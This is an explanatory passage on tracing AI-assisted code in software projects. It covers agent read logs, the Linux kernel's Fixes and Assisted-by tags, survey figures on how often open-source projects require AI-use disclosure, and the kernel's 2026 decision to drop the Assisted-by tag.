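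A record that an agent read a file doesn't prove that the agent copied from it. Agents read a lot of code that they never imitate, and a common flaw may come from the model's training instead, so someone still has to test each possible copy found through the log. The log also misses copies that people made by hand. The method is inferred from what such a log contains, and how many copied flaws it would find in practice is unknown.

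When Linux developers fix a bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system, they normally add a `Fixes` tag that names the commit that introduced the bug. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* tells assistants to include this tag too. A company that did the same could look up that commit in its agents' logs as soon as someone fixed the bug.

### Marks on AI-written code

Public projects can't see what happened on a contributor's computer, so many ask contributors to say whether AI helped. This disclosure may be a statement in the pull request or a line at the end of the commit message, such as `Co-Authored-By` or `Assisted-by`. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project that asks contributors to choose among three levels, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) finds that few projects ask for the prompts,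 and the main purpose of disclosure is to help reviewers decide how to read a contribution.

Projects differ on whether to require these marks. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined AI policies in popular projects and found that 48.8% require disclosure and 46.6% give no guidance. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that, among projects whose agent instruction files set rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting AI and 3.5% require it.

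The marks are far from complete even where projects ask for them. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found that 4.56% of 2026 pull requests disclosed AI use in the median of eight scientific Python projects, all of which request disclosure. The median was 0.43% for 11 quantum computing projects, only three of which request disclosure. One person's habits can also dominate a project's figures. In one project, half of the 2026 commits carried a disclosure, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no co-author lines from AI agents in 23,065 commits by students on a design course, although some students mentioned AI tools in their READMEs.

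The Linux kernel's standard `Assisted-by` tag originally named the AI tool and the model's version. Within the year, in July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that model names gave "free advertising" to software companies and gave developers little information. The change also removed the one detail that would have let someone find all the code from a model with a known weakness. In the discussion of the patch, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags before applying patches, so some tags never reached the project's history.

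In October, senior kernel developers met and agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10%, carried it. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a contributor may use AI for only some changes, but the developers at the meeting assumed that many people were leaving the tag out. Some hadn't read the rule, and others feared hostility toward AI users. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) adds that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who had wanted to keep the tag, came to support its removal.

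Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. Attendees at the meeting suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent change record. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects that it will be hard to tell whether a serious defect found later came from AI-written code. That is a loss for anyone studying AI's effect on the kernel. But so many tags were missing that the absence of one was never good evidence that a person had written the code.

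The Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding the `Signed-off-by` line that certifies a contribution. The person who submits the code must review all of it and sign it, and still takes full responsibility for it. An investigator who finds a copied flaw therefore knows whom to ask, but the submitter may not know which files the assistant read.
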